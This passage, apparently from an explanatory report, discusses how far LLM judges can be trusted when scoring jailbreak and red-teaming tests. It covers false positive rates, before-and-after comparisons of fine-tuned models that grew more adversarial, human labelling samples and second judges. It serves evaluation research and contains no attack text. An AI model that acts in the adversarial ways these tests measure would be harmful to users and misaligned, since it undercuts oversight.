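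The judge was much less reliable when giving reasons for its scores. People and the judge largely agreed on which desired behaviours were present, with an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the F1 score for undesired behaviours was only 0.11. When this judge gives a low overall score, the score is therefore more trustworthy than the judge's explanation of what went wrong.

Domingues and colleagues reduced the effect of judge errors by measuring change. They scored each model before and after the extra training, on the same questions. If the judge's error rates stay the same, subtracting the two observed rates removes the constant part of the error:

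change in observed rate = (TPR - FPR) × change in true rate.

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, a rise in the true rate of adversarial behaviour from 10% to 40% appears as a rise from 27% to 48%. The measured increase is too small, but a model whose behaviour has not changed shows no increase, whatever the judge's false positive rate.

The assumption of constant error rates may fail when training changes a model's style. In this study, the share of coherent replies fell by up to 26.5 percentage points, and the researchers excluded incoherent replies from the scores. As a control, they trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the judges were not simply reacting to the test questions or to training on that subject.

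They also computed the changes separately with a Llama judge and a GPT judge before averaging them, which keeps one judge's stricter scale from dominating. The average increase ranged from 0.001 for the most resistant model to 0.565 for the least resistant, out of a maximum of 1. A judge would need very different error rates on those two models to reverse their order. The order of the models in the middle, at 0.197 to 0.236, is less certain, especially because the human check relied on one annotator and each model had only one training run per dataset.

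### Human labels, error limits and a second judge

The most direct way to find a judge's error rates is to compare its scores with held-out human labels, which played no part in choosing or adjusting the judge. Testers need these labels for each target and kind of attack, because pooling them would have hidden the GPT judge's near-total failure on DeepSeek in Song and colleagues' study. The labelled sample must also include replies that the judge marked harmless, or testers can't estimate how many successful attacks it missed.

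A small sample can leave the corrected rate very uncertain. In the worked example, suppose a tester estimates target A's FPR by labelling 100 harmless replies, 20 of which the judge had flagged. The margin of error on the FPR is about 8 points either way. Even if the other figures are exact, the true rate could be from 0% to 19%. With 1,000 harmless replies, the range narrows to 7% to 13%.

Random sampling wastes a lot of labelling effort when successes are rare. Wang, Lin and colleagues instead labelled extra replies that the judge had marked as full or partial compliance, then reweighted the results to match how often each label occurred. After reweighting, the judge was right about whether a reply fully complied 98% of the time, but only 58% of the replies it marked as full compliance did fully comply.

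Testers can also set limits on the judge's errors before they see the ranking. Suppose they use a judge only if its TPR is at least 0.85 and its FPR at most 0.05 for every target. An observed rate of 27% then means a true rate between 23% and 32%, and an observed 22% means one between 18% and 26%. The ranges overlap, so the testers should report a tie. Choosing the limits in advance prevents them from accepting a weak judge because they like its ranking. Domingues and colleagues similarly set rules in advance for excluding unclear verdicts and small samples, and for flagging models whose general ability had fallen too far.

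If a judge reports very few successful attacks, its false positive rate on those replies must be low, which can be established without human labels. Under one attack, GPT-5.2 found no full compliance by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 200 runs of up to ten replies each. If it had wrongly marked 1% of replies as full compliance, independently of one another, about 19 of 200 ten-reply runs would have counted as successes. False positives must therefore have been rare under this attack, although the judge could still have missed real compliance.

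A second judge from another family is cheaper than human labels and can show that a ranking depends on the choice of judge, as when Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-7B changed places with other models. Replies the two judges disagree on are good candidates for human review, as is a sample of each target's replies that they agree on.
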